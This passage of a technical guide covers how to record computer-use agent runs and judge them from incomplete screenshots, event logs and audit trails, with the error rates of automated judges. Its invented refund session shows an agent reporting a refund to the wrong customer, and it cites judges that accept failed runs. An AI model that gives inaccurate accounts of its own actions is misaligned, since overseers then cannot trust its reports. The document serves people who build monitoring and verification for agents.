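| The page closes before the observer reports | a page change just after an action, with no message | collect waiting records as the page closes |
| An accessibility query is slow | a long gap between the event and the reading | query one element, not the whole tree |

MDN's clock updates once a minute, but a countdown in seconds would produce 60 entries a minute. Excluding the `timer` role doesn't always prevent this, because the developer may also have marked the clock as a polite live region. On Windows, UI Automation may report a text change after a user clicks a button to update a field, even if the text stays the same.

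A canvas is an area where a page draws its own pixels. The browser has no record that some of those pixels form a word, so an error message drawn on a canvas doesn't change the element tree. A remote desktop may show the other computer's entire screen as one canvas. The pixel-change gates from the previous section can trigger recording in these cases, with text recognition added if the reviewer needs to search the messages. If the builder controls the remote computer, running a recorder inside it works better.

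A message can also disappear before the harness reads it. If a page adds a toast and removes it before the observer's function runs, a search of the page finds nothing, but the observer's record still contains the removed element and its text. A harness that relies on this record could then report a toast that never appeared on screen, because the browser may not have drawn it. Android handles one case of disappearing text well. When a titled pane disappears, the event includes its old title because the element may be gone.

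Turning an observer off deletes any records it hasn't delivered, and leaving the page may delete them too. Microsoft advises calling `takeRecords()` before turning the observer off if the data matters. A script can also call it in the page's `pagehide` event, which helps capture errors that appear just before a redirect.

PC Tracker didn't save full accessibility trees because reading one took from tens of seconds to minutes. By then the toast has closed, and the tree may combine elements from several moments. OpenCUA's tool did save these trees and was designed not to disturb the user, but its published description doesn't include how long each one took. Recording an event rarely requires the full tree. PC Tracker looked up only the element under a click, which was fast enough to do every time.

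### Passwords, codes and other people's messages

Event-triggered capture collects a lot of private information because its triggers are often messages. A log of typed text can contain a password, and a phone notification can contain a one-time code or a message from someone who never agreed to the recording. URLs can be just as sensitive, since the callback URL in a sign-in often contains a temporary code that gives access to an account.

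Sensitive values should be masked before the recorder writes anything to disk. For password fields, the entry can keep the field's name and note that the agent typed into it. For web addresses, the harness can keep the website, the path and the list of requested permissions, and remove codes and tokens. Playwright traces need particular care because they may store the text of a typing command, including a password. rrweb masks password fields by default, but not one-time codes in ordinary text.

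Frames need masking too, because although a password field usually shows dots, a one-time code is readable both in the banner and in the text field where the agent types it. The entry's `box` field gives the message's position, so the recorder can cover that rectangle in every saved frame. It also has to cover it in any video and in the stored model inputs.

One-time codes are hard to find automatically. A rule that masks every six-digit number would also hide order numbers and prices, which the reviewer may need. A narrower rule could require a nearby word such as "code" or "verification", but it would miss some messages.

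Sometimes the reviewer only needs to know whether the agent entered the code it received. The recorder could store a *hash* of each code, a scrambled value that is the same whenever the input is the same. Mixing a random secret key into each hash and deleting the key after the run prevents anyone from recovering a six-digit code by trying all million possible values. The reviewer can still compare hashes within the run.

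It is better to collect fewer of other people's messages than to mask them afterward. The agent can have its own account and machine, with notifications turned off for unrelated applications. On Android, the recorder can use the package name to keep text only from applications in the task. For other applications, it can store the time, the application's name and "text withheld". An Android event may also lack data because the developer marked part of the screen as sensitive, so missing text isn't always a fault in the recorder.

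The builder also has to decide how long to keep the frames and the masked text. The masked text can stay as long as the action log, but frames show much more than the event that triggered them, so it is reasonable to delete them sooner, perhaps after 30 days unless someone is investigating the run. PC Tracker stored its data locally and let users inspect what it had recorded, and OpenCUA's annotators signed consent forms. Neither arrangement covers someone else whose message appears on the screen.

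### A minimum set of triggers

For a browser agent, four triggers cover most of the losses described so far:

1. **The agent's own input**, with the form values before and after each action. This is cheap, and it shows what the agent was about to submit.
2. **Dialogs opening and closing.** Software can answer them in milliseconds, and frames of the page don't show them.
3. **Page changes and network redirects.** Addresses disappear quickly, and even continuous video misses a server redirect.
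4. **Live regions.** They supply the text of many toasts and errors without recording every change to the page.

A full accessibility tree and a log of every attribute change can wait until a particular application needs them.

A desktop agent needs a slightly different set:

1. **The agent's own input**, with the name of the control under each click, because a click at the right coordinates can land in the wrong window.
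2. **Windows opening and closing**, with their titles. This catches dialogs and windows that cover the target.
3. **System notifications**, which may be the only sign of an event in an application that isn't on the screen.
4. **A pixel-change trigger**, because many desktop applications send incomplete events and some send none.

A desktop agent that works mostly in a browser also needs the browser triggers, because the operating system may report the browser window but nothing useful about the page inside it.

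## Judging a run from a record with gaps

Many runs reach a reviewer with none of these events logged, only a few frames and a list of actions. The reviewer, who may be a person or a program, then has to work out which claims about the run the record can support. This procedure works for both:

1. List the capture times in order, with the length of each interval and the actions that fell in it. If the log has no capture times, the times of the API calls give limits.
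2. Mark every interval in which the agent did something that is hard to reverse or affects someone else, such as paying, sending, deleting, sharing or granting access. Pressing Enter counts if it could have submitted a form.
3. For each marked interval, write down the different histories that fit both frames. At least one should be a history in which the task failed.
4. Look for a trace elsewhere that would differ between those histories, such as an entry in the application's own log.
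5. Grade each claim as observed, inferred or unknown.

A claim is *observed* if a frame, a logged event or stored application data shows it directly. It is *inferred* if nothing shows it directly but only one plausible history fits the evidence. The reviewer should write down the assumption that rules out other histories, so that someone can revise the grade if the assumption is wrong. A claim is *unknown* if it is true in some plausible histories that fit the evidence and false in others.

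The agent's own account is never enough to count a claim as observed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks finished runs. It separates *attested* evidence, such as a stored file or a frame from after an action, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's closing message. A frame from before a click also counts only as asserted evidence of what the click did. The software marks a requirement as met only if attested evidence supports it, as unmet only if two separate checks refute it, and otherwise as unknown.

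People find this discipline hard too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who gave an agent credit for listing the services at several UPS locations. The services sounded normal for UPS, but no screenshot showed them. The annotator noticed this only after reading an automated judge's explanation.

### Why "no error visible" doesn't mean "no error occurred"

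Suppose that before looking at the frames, a reviewer thinks there is a probability $p$ that an error message appeared, and that the frames would show such a message with probability $c$. If they show none, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{error message} \mid \text{none in the frames}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

When $p$ is 10% and the capture chance $c$ is 80%, finding no error message in the frames lowers the probability to 2.2%. When $c$ is 27%, the probability falls only to 7.5%. If the message always closes before the batch ends, $c$ is zero and the frames provide no evidence about whether it appeared, however many there are.

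In the delivery-address run, $c$ could be about 80% or close to zero, depending on the server's response times, so the same clean-looking frames could be fairly good evidence or almost none.

Some failures never produce an error message. If only a share $s$ of failures do, replacing $c$ with $sc$ in the formula gives the probability of a failure. If $s$ is one half, even a perfect recording that shows no error lowers a 10% chance of failure only to 5.3%. Many of the failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed in open-source agents were silent.

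Something's absence from the screenshots is better evidence that it never appeared if it would have stayed on the screen. Rosset and colleagues let a judge accept an agent's report that a business offers no online booking if no page in the screenshots has a booking button, unless it is common knowledge that the business takes bookings online. This is reasonable because a booking button would normally stay on the page. The same inference fails for a toast notification, which can appear and vanish between screenshots.

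### Where traces survive

Many applications keep data that can settle what the frames leave open.

| Trace | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Notification history | the text and time of a system notification | toasts inside an application; whether the model received the text |
| Application audit log | which account changed which record, and when | what the screen showed; who was using a shared account |
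| Browser history | which pages the browser visited, and when | what the agent clicked or agreed to there |
| Sent mail | the final text, the recipients and the time | earlier drafts; emails that the application's server sent itself |
| Undo history | the order of recent edits in an open document | when they happened; changes on a server |

Each trace is available only under certain conditions. Android keeps a notification history only if someone turned it on beforehand, and it generally goes back only a day. Chrome's history file usually includes redirects that its history page hides, but the file is lost if the agent's browser runs with a temporary profile that the harness deletes afterwards. Undo history often disappears when the application closes, so it is worth checking first. Version history, if the application has one, lasts longer and usually includes timestamps.

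An audit log is often the best of these because it records what the server accepted, sometimes with the old value as well. But a missing entry means little unless the application normally logs that kind of action. A reviewer can check this by performing the action once in a test account and seeing what entry appears, if any. If the agent has its own account, the log also separates the agent's changes from a person's.

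Sun and colleagues found that their software could reach a verdict on 45% of runs of Android tasks from the interface alone, and on 82% when it could also read files, databases and settings. It wrongly accepted three runs either way. In one run, the agent recorded three video clips although the task called for one. Two other automated judges passed that run, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips.

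Reviewers could adopt two of the researchers' habits. The researchers saved a copy of the application's storage before each run, because a reviewer who finds three clips afterwards needs to know how many were there at the start. They also treat a failed search for a file as weak evidence, since the file may be somewhere unexpected. Copying the data before examining it also makes sense, because opening an email can mark it as read.

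### A refund in 12 seconds

In this invented session, an agent in a support console has to refund €48 to a customer, Jon Hale. The model returns five actions in one batch, and the harness accepts browser dialogs automatically.

```
time      what happens
 0.0 s    FRAME 1: empty refund form, "Refunds today: 0"
 2.8 s    action 1: click the customer box
 3.0 s    action 2: type "Jon Hale"
 3.7 s    suggestions: "Jon Haley, Leeds" and "Jon Hale, York"
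 3.8 s    action 3: press Tab; the box changes to "Jon Haley"
 3.9 s    action 4: type "48.00" in the amount box
 4.4 s    action 5: click "Refund"
 4.8 s    dialog: "Refund €48.00 to Jon Haley?"
 5.05 s   the harness accepts the dialog
 5.4 s    sign-in page: "Continuing as p.shaw"
 6.2 s    the browser returns to the console
 6.4 s    toast: "Refund RF-5520 sent"
10.0 s    the console finishes loading
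10.4 s    the toast closes
12.0 s    FRAME 2: empty refund form, "Refunds today: 1 (€48.00)"
```

The agent reports that it refunded €48 to Jon Hale. The reviewer has the action list and two frames taken 12 seconds apart, with a payment made between them. Several sequences of events fit this record. The refund may have gone to Jon Hale, or a suggestion may have replaced his name. The console may or may not have asked for confirmation. A colleague could also have made a €48 refund in those 12 seconds while the agent's attempt failed, but that is unlikely enough to ignore.

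Suppose the reviewer then opens the console's audit log and finds refund RF-5520, made out to Jon Haley by the account p.shaw.

| Claim | From the frames and actions | With the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| The console recorded a €48 refund | observed | observed |
| The agent's click caused it | inferred | inferred |
| The refund went to Jon Hale | unknown | observed to be false |
| The console displayed the recipient's name before the refund | unknown | unknown |
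| No error message appeared | unknown | unknown |

The agent typed the name Jon Hale, but a suggestion may have replaced it, as in the parcel example, so the claim about him shouldn't be graded as inferred. The claim that the click caused the refund stays inferred because the log identifies only the account, p.shaw, and a person may have been using it at the same time. The browser history would probably show the visit to the sign-in page, but not the account used to sign in. Sent mail and undo history are unlikely to help, because the console's server would send any receipt and the refund isn't an edit to a document.

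The model never received a frame showing "Jon Haley", so the agent didn't ignore the name in the dialog. The mistake happened because the agent pressed Tab without checking the box and the harness approves payments by itself.

The table compares what four kinds of record would contain, assuming that the extra frames show the whole display and that taking them doesn't change the timing.

| Record | What it holds | Question it leaves open |
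|---|---|---|
| One frame per batch | the empty form before and after, and the action list | Who received the money? |
| One frame per action | "Jon Haley" and the amount, just before the click on "Refund" | What happened after the click, including any confirmation or sign-in? |
| 3 samples per second | the changed name, the dialog, the sign-in page and the toast | What accepted the dialog? |
| Event-triggered capture | form values, the dialog's text and what answered it, page addresses, the toast's text | Did the payment company pay the money out? |

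One frame per action is enough to answer the most important question here, because the wrong name stayed in the box while the agent typed the amount. If the agent had entered the amount first and then pressed Enter in the customer box, that single action might have both changed the name and submitted the form, with no frame in between.

At three samples per second, the dialog appears in one frame, at 5.0 seconds. It was open for only a quarter of a second, so the samples could have missed it if they had started slightly earlier or later. They do miss the list of suggestions, which was open for a tenth of a second. The samples must also bypass the pixel-change gate, which would probably discard the frame where "Hale" becomes "Haley".

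Event-triggered capture leaves the reviewer with the fewest unanswered questions, but even a complete record of the interface can't show what happened outside it. "Refund sent" may mean only that the console passed the request on. To find out whether Jon Haley received €48, the reviewer needs the payment company's records.

### How often automated judges err

Developers increasingly use a model to judge agent runs, to score agents and to choose runs for training. The model typically receives the task and the screenshots, sometimes with the action list, and labels the run a success or a failure. Several studies from 2026 measured how often these labels are wrong.

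Rosset and colleagues compared their judge, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier ones on 140 web runs labeled by people. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people carrying out pairs of similar tasks. Judges received some recordings with the right instruction and others with the instruction from the paired task, so that competent work on the wrong task counted as a failure. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExeVRM, a model trained to judge runs from what the paper calls execution video. The last two rows of the table come from Sun and colleagues' tests on OSWorld.

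| Judge | Runs | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 140 | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 140 | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 140 | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 528 | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 528 | 25% | 23% |
| ExeVRM 8B | 789 | about 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, final screenshot only | 361 | 28% | 25% |
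| VeriCUA, with Gemini 3 Flash | 361 | 14% | 29% |

(The 18% for ExeVRM is calculated from its published precision and recall. VeriCUA's rejections include runs on which it gave no verdict.)

The rates aren't comparable between studies, because the tasks differ and Lù and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult. These judges also use models older than GPT-6, so current ones may do better. But a stronger model doesn't necessarily reduce both kinds of error. When Rosset and colleagues upgraded WebJudge to GPT-5.2, the share of failed runs it accepted fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 33% to 57%.

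Judges with access to application data tend to do better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge that read screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that checked the application's state agreed on 113. Such programs also make mistakes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that OSWorld's test scripts accepted no failed runs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rejected about 35 successful ones. In one case, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of allowed names.

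A judge can also decline to answer. VeriCUA gave a verdict on 78% of the OSWorld runs, and 89% of those verdicts were right. On recorded web runs, it could settle only 33% from screenshots alone, but 75% when the recording also included accessibility trees. For the rest, it used its quick initial verdict. Its overall accuracy was 80% with or without the trees, but with them, far more of its verdicts were based on evidence that a reviewer could check. A builder who uses such a judge should store any "unknown" grades along with the verdict, because the verdict alone doesn't show whether it was a guess.

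### Do missing frames cause these errors?

None of these studies isolates missing intermediate states as a cause. The errors that Lù and colleagues describe are mostly overlooked requirements and side effects. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which someone had posted a project update to an all-staff channel, although the instruction didn't call for that.

Song and colleagues come closest. They conclude that dense video works better than a few screenshots, and mention brief dialogs among the details that can decide a verdict. But their video consists of one screenshot per step, taken after the action and played at one frame per second, so it would contain frames 1 and 2 of a batched refund but nothing that happened between them.

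Their comparison is also weaker than it looks. ExeVRM 4B scored 81% on recordings of people using Ubuntu, while the untrained model it was built on scored 58.5% with only the last screenshot and a short action list. Training probably accounts for part of that difference. The two methods also seem to have been tested on different mixes of runs. The published precision and recall imply that, on Mac and Windows, about 75% of the runs were successes in the test with few screenshots, compared with half in the video test.

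Nayak and colleagues argue that loading indicators and other brief feedback in their 30-frame-per-second recordings are critical for judging runs accurately. The claim is plausible, but they present it as a use for the recordings, not as an experimental result.

Some of these tests could hardly detect the problem. If the people who label the runs see the same screenshots as the judge, neither can know about an error that appeared only between screenshots. Both call the run a success, and the study counts this as agreement. Benchmarks that check the application's final state can expose these cases only when their checks cover them.

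A direct test would give one judge the same runs twice, once with one frame per step and once with the frames in between as well. The labels would come from application data. Some runs would need a deciding event that was visible only between steps. Lù and colleagues have 166 hours of continuous screen video that could be a starting point. They gave their judges one screenshot per step and left judging from the video to future work.

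### Searching a history with one frame every five seconds

*StreamEmbed* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different kind of tool for reviewers. The software indexes screenshots as they arrive so that someone can search them later with a question such as "When did I check the airline's size rules?" One stated purpose is to let people check what an agent did.

They tested it on two workers' screen histories and on 78 hours of GPT-6.1 Sol using an Ubuntu desktop, all recorded at one screenshot every five seconds. The agent's history contains about 56,000 screenshots in 787 recordings, each covering one small task. The index for a year of screenshots, at eight hours a day, takes up only 0.13 GB of memory, not counting the images.

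Search found the right recordings less often in the agent's history than in the two workers' histories. On average, the ten best matches included a screenshot from 58% of the recordings needed to answer a question about the agent, compared with 82% and 83% for the workers. For agent questions that required several recordings, the figure was 39%. Because search misses so many relevant recordings, an empty result is poor evidence that something didn't happen. Even when search finds the right recording, the reviewer may have to look through the rest of it, since any screenshot from that recording counts as a match.

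These scores also don't cover events between screenshots. Ko and colleagues had another model check that the agent's recorded screens and actions supported each answer, so the test probably has no questions about a toast that no screenshot caught.

In the refund session, starting the five-second clock one second later would change what a reviewer could learn. Screenshots at 0, 5 and 10 seconds would show the dialog with Jon Haley's name and the toast with the reference number. Screenshots at 1, 6 and 11 seconds would show an empty form, the sign-in page and the console again. A reviewer with the later set would learn that the agent had passed through a sign-in page, but not who received the money.

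The interval could be shorter, since StreamEmbed needs about 0.6 seconds to index one of the agent's screenshots on a laptop's graphics processor. It could keep up with one screenshot per second, although that would occupy the processor most of the time. A builder who wants the history only for later review can record at a higher rate and index the screenshots after the run.
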